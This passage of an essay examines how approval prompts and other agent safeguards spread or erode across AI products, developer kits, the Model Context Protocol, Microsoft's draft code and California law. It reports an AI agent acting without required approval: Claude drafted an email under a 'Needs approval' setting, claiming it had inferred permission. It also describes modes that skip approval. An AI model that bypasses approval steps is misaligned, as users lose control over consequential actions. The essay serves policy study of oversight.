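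An API limit may also push people toward models with fewer safeguards. A developer who switches to a downloaded model avoids the API's filters and account checks, and can train the model to stop refusing requests. In the second case above, if agents on the new models did twice as much harm per use, total harm would rise by 9% even though agent use fell.

A provider therefore has the most to gain from an API limit on tasks that its model does much better than any rival model. For ordinary bug fixes, where a cheaper model does nearly as well, the same limit would mainly move customers to another provider.

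## How one product's choices become common practice

The calculations so far assume that one company limits its product or API and other developers change nothing. If others adopt the same limit, it covers more agent use, and the people it blocks have fewer alternatives. Suppose a product with 10% of agent use blocks half of that, and 30% of the blocked use moves elsewhere. The limit then removes 3.5% of all agent use. If rivals with another 40% of agent use copy the limit, and only 20% of the blocked use now moves elsewhere, the limit removes 20% of all agent use.

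Developers who are free to ignore a product may still copy it deliberately or start from sample code that includes its settings. A technical standard can recommend a practice, customers can come to expect it, and a legislature can require it. The practice of asking users to approve a consequential action, such as a purchase, has spread in several of these ways, and the option to turn off these requests has spread too.

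### From Auto-GPT to Operator

In the spring of 2023, Auto-GPT asked its user to authorise each step by default. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, December 2023) later called user approval a standard way to limit an agent's worst failures. It gives the example of an assistant that is asked to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The assistant's maker could have required approval for purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent before selling the ticket.

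Shavit and colleagues also recognized that a person who has to approve many actions quickly may become a "rubber stamp", and they asked whether reviewers should have to spend a minimum time on high-stakes decisions. For less serious actions that were easy to reverse, they suggested a record that the user could check afterwards.

OpenAI applied much of this in Operator, an agent with its own web browser, which it launched in January 2025. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test in which the model, without safeguards, handled 100 typical requests and made 13 troublesome mistakes. Eight were easy to undo, but the others included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

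OpenAI then trained Operator's model to ask before it completed actions such as purchases. In a test of 607 tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have, and OpenAI estimated that asking cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Operator also refused bank transactions and stock trades. On email sites, it had a "watch mode" that paused it when the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI kept the confirmations and watch mode when it moved Operator to a newer model that May.

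Some of the caution was in Operator's hidden instructions, which a security researcher extracted. Willison (2025) reported in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* that these instructions told the model to ask the user before the final step of any task with outside effects, but not before steps such as adding an item to a cart. Operator would therefore ask a traveller booking a flight only once, just before payment.

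OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced that developers would soon be able to call the same model through the API. They would get a model trained to ask users for confirmation, but not Operator's instructions or watch mode. Whether their agents asked as often as Operator would depend partly on what they copied from it.

### What five commercial agents share

By mid-2026, asking was common but far from uniform. For Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, researchers set up five agents on fresh accounts, changed the permission settings one at a time, and watched what each agent did with email or files. Four of the five asked the user at least some of the time:

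| Agent | When it asked | What the user could change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Before every action covered by a permission | Could not approve in advance or turn the prompts off |
| Codex | By default | Could let a model review actions instead, for the whole session |
| Claude chatbot | Usually, under "Needs approval" | Could always allow or block each tool |
| Claude Cowork | Before gaining access to files | Could not withdraw access from an old session within the app |
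| ChatGPT, agent mode | No opportunity to approve or deny | No permission settings for its remote browser |

The last row is surprising because agent mode is the successor to Operator, which OpenAI folded into it in July 2025. In the study, agent mode opened Gmail without needing permission, unlike ChatGPT's chat mode. Evidently, a practice can weaken even within the company that promoted it. However, the example tasks involved email and files, so the study does not show whether agent mode would still stop before a purchase.

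An approval setting may also provide less control than its label suggests. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", Michael and Roesner saw it create an email draft without asking. According to the browser's log, the software had marked the action as not requiring approval. Claude's stated reason was that it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and told Anthropic in July. A rival could therefore copy Claude's menu without giving users the control it appears to offer.

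All five agents come from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the study covers two companies' choices and can't show whether small developers followed them.

### Sample code and developer kits

Small developers often start from someone else's code. When OpenAI released Operator's model to developers in March 2025, the API could attach safety checks to a reply, for example if a web page seemed to contain malicious instructions. The developer's program had to acknowledge a check before the model would continue. OpenAI's sample program showed the warning to the user and asked for a yes or no. Developers who built on the sample got that question by default, though they could replace it with code that always answered yes.

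The interactive version of mini-SWE-agent, a short coding agent, normally shows a similar prompt asking the user to confirm each shell command. Its developers did not have to include the prompt, and anyone who downloads the program can remove it. Benchmark runs leave it out because no user is there to answer.

Agent-building kits can also spread faults to the products built with them. Agno's *Enforce human approval for MCP tool calls* (2026) announces that a confirmation setting in its kit "now correctly applies" to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which implies that the setting had previously failed for those tools. A developer could have turned approval on, tested it with an ordinary tool and shipped an agent that still called MCP tools without asking.

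Agno aimed the feature at organisations with compliance rules. A bank that requires an approval step gives kit makers a reason to build one, and hobbyists who use the same kit get the option too, though they still have to choose which tools need confirmation. A kit that required confirmation for every payment tool by default would probably spread the practice much further.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

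The Model Context Protocol (MCP) might spread practices more effectively because applications and services must follow the same standard to communicate, but it recommends human approval of tool calls without requiring it. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), from the July revision, says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call, and that applications should show confirmation prompts. In the protocol, SHOULD means that developers may depart from the advice if they have a good reason and have weighed the consequences, whereas MUST marks an absolute requirement. A flight-booking agent can therefore comply without ever asking the user for confirmation, if its developer has such a reason.

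The Model Context Protocol overview has wording that seems stricter but is not binding. Under it, applications "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and the same page defines such words as binding only in capitals. The protocol also cannot enforce its safety principles, according to the page. The November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) already used the SHOULD wording, so the July revision did not tighten it.

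The rule would be hard to enforce even if the word were MUST. Suppose an airline runs an MCP server that sells tickets. The call it receives contains the tool's name, the flight details and some technical information about the program that sent it. The standard message doesn't record whether a person clicked "approve". The protocol lets a server request more input before it finishes a call, so the airline could send a form that asks the customer to confirm a $274 payment, but the program that sent the call could fill in the form automatically. To be confident that a person had agreed, the airline would need something outside the protocol, such as a code that a bank sends to the customer's phone.

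Programming tools can make a recommendation feel more like a rule. agent-sh's *MCP-005* describes a check that flags tools with no provision for user consent. It rates the problem as high severity, although the Model Context Protocol only recommends consent ("SHOULD"). In its example, a file-deletion tool fails the check, and the corrected version adds a field called "requiresApproval". But that field is not in the protocol's own list of tool fields, so an application can ignore it, and the agent could still delete files without asking even after the developer has cleared the warning.

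### How modes that skip approval spread

Letting an agent act without asking for approval is just as old as having it ask. Auto-GPT's 2023 documentation described a "continuous mode" that ran without user authorisation, and warned that the mode was potentially dangerous. The person who launched ChaosGPT used this mode.

Coding agents made it common to offer a mode that runs commands without asking the user. By early 2025 the code editor Cursor had one called "YOLO mode", for "you only live once". Claude Code, launched that February, had an option named "dangerously-skip-permissions". In April, Anthropic recommended it to programmers for routine work such as fixing style errors, preferably in an isolated container without internet access. OpenAI released its command-line version of Codex the same month with a "full auto" mode, which cut off the network and confined the agent's changes to the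 project folder. Google's Gemini CLI followed in June with an option called "yolo", and mini-SWE-agent has one too. Codex later used the same name for a mode that removed both the approvals and the isolation.

These modes solve practical problems. A long repair stalls if the agent needs permission while its user is at lunch, and an agent that runs overnight on a server has nobody to ask. Frequent prompts also tire people. Michael and Roesner cite research in which overwhelmed users ignored warnings or granted too much access. Journalists complained about Operator's confirmations from the start, and Futurism wrote that the confirmations undercut the premise of an agent that acts on the user's behalf.

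Anthropic has since tried to interrupt users less without removing every check. In October 2025 it gave Claude Code a sandbox that lets the agent work freely within set boundaries, and reported that this cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. In March 2026 it introduced an "auto mode", in which a model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Michael and Roesner consider this less risky than skipping approval altogether, but they object that users have little control over what the reviewing model allows.

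Broad access also spread through open-source software. OpenClaw, the free agent that many Claude subscribers used, became popular in early 2026 because it could manage people's messages, files and online accounts from their own computers. By default, its main session ran commands directly on the owner's machine. Other developers soon released programs that clearly imitated it, with names such as NanoClaw and PicoClaw. NanoClaw's developer kept the idea of a personal agent but removed part of its access by running it in a container, which was the program's main attraction.

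Competition may favour the permissive practice. Shavit and colleagues describe a software company that feels pressure to use coding agents without supervision because it believes its rival is doing so, even though the agents occasionally write code with serious security flaws. Eventually every firm's software is vulnerable. Shavit and colleagues also expected companies to cut back on monitoring to undercut one another on price. Users notice at once that a rival's agent asks fewer questions, but they may never notice when a question stops an agent from buying the wrong ticket.

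Still, most of these coding tools ask for approval unless the user turns the prompts off, and even Claude Code's most experienced users kept some form of approval in over half of their sessions. Developers have most widely copied the combination of a prompt and a way to turn it off. A cautious company can influence whether tools ask by default and how much protection remains when the user turns the prompt off.

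### Copying and independent invention

Two companies can add the same confirmation prompt without either copying the other. Shops had customers confirm their orders, and phones required permission to share a location, long before anyone sold an AI agent. A developer whose test agent buys the wrong ticket will think of adding a confirmation button without having seen Operator.

If every developer would have added the prompt anyway, the first product to have one did not lead other developers to add theirs. All the limits together would still produce the 20% in the opening example, but the first company's decision would account for much less of it.

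Shared details that serve no purpose are better evidence of copying than a shared solution. A feature that skips approval doesn't need to be called "yolo", so the word's appearance in several coding agents suggests their makers were watching one another. "Dangerously" is weaker evidence, because web programmers already knew it from React, a popular toolkit with a risky feature that has the word in its name. Willison noticed that OpenAI's Operator looked very similar to Anthropic's October 2024 demonstration, with a chat panel on the left and the agent's screen on the right. OpenAI may have copied the layout, or the two companies may have independently chosen an obvious design.

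In Michael and Roesner's review of research, only three of the 21 permission systems relied on the user to judge actions as they came up, while four of the five commercial agents did so at least some of the time. The companies may have copied one another instead of the research, but they could easily have arrived at confirmation boxes separately, since these are simple to build. Academics also have to propose something new, which could explain why so few of their systems take this approach.

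Developer kits offer the best chance to test whether one product's choices spread to others. Suppose a kit's maker changes the setting for payment tools from "never ask" to "always ask" on 1 March. Researchers could compare public projects that developers started from the kit in February with those they started in March. The dangers of agents would hardly have changed in a month, so a jump in confirmation prompts would mostly be due to the kit. Repeating the comparison after a change from "always ask" to "never ask" would show whether permissive settings spread more easily than cautious ones.

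### Microsoft's draft code of conduct

A company can also try to set a norm by publishing one. Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026, with behavioural limits for its in-house MAI models (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). The draft is 37 pages long and aims to keep people in meaningful control (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Microsoft intends it to guide model development in 2027 and beyond.

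THE Journal reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than work around its rules. If the travel agent could find a fare under $300 only by bypassing an approval step, a model that followed the code would report that it had failed.

Microsoft had not used the draft in training at publication, so there is no behaviour to judge yet. If training succeeds, the rules would affect outside developers who call an MAI model, but not anyone who uses a different one. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* page promotes an MAI coding model built into GitHub Copilot, but Copilot's users can also choose models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

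The code's wider influence therefore depends on whether other companies adopt its ideas. Microsoft invited public comments on the draft, which gives outsiders a reason to study it and perhaps borrow from it. Microsoft was following others, at least in form. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023, and OpenAI published its Model Spec, a description of how its models should behave, in 2024. Such documents are now common among large AI companies, but it is much harder to tell whether they make the models more alike, because companies can use similar words about human control and train for different things.

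### Rules that cover every application

Common practice can gain legal force without a new statute. Shavit and colleagues suggested that agreed best practices could help courts decide what a prudent developer should have done. If nearly every booking agent asks before paying, a customer who loses money to one that doesn't has a better argument that its developer was careless. But if paying without asking becomes normal, the developer can argue that it followed common practice.

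A statute can bind developers who would never copy a cautious product. California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. The operator must also have a published procedure for preventing suicidal content and referring users at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

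The law defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. It has no exemption for small firms and applies regardless of who trained the model. If a student builds a companion app on OpenAI's API and attracts 300 users, some of them in California, the student is the operator and must provide the disclosure, the crisis procedure and the reminders for minors. ChatGPT's own safeguards are no defence, since the student's users never see ChatGPT. OpenAI is probably not the operator of this app, because it only supplies the model. A user injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

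The wrapper argument fails against a rule of this kind, at least for apps offered to the public, because outside developers who could otherwise leave out another company's reminder are legally required to include one themselves. Compliance is harder for the student than for a large company, since both need a crisis procedure and the student has no lawyers. Kit makers could reduce that burden by building in the timer and the disclosure, and their customers in places without such a rule might then leave both switched on.

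The history of the reminder again shows how hard it is to identify copying. In December 2024, the companion chatbot company Character.AI announced that it would notify users after an hour on its service. Senator Steve Padilla introduced the California bill the following month. He may have drawn on the company's design, but the announcement and the bill both followed a widely reported lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old Character.AI user.

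The law does not require approval before actions, and it excludes bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service, so it normally wouldn't cover a flight-booking agent. A similar law for agents could require every agent on sale to ask before spending money. In the earlier example, one company's limit removed 14% of all agent use. If a law made products with 90% of agent use block half of that use, and leakage fell to 10% because the lawful alternatives also asked for approval, the law would remove about 40% of all agent use.

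The remaining leakage would go to people the law can't easily reach. Sellers abroad may ignore it, and small developers may never hear of it. Someone who writes an agent only for themselves has no customers to protect, and would probably not count as an operator under a law worded like California's.
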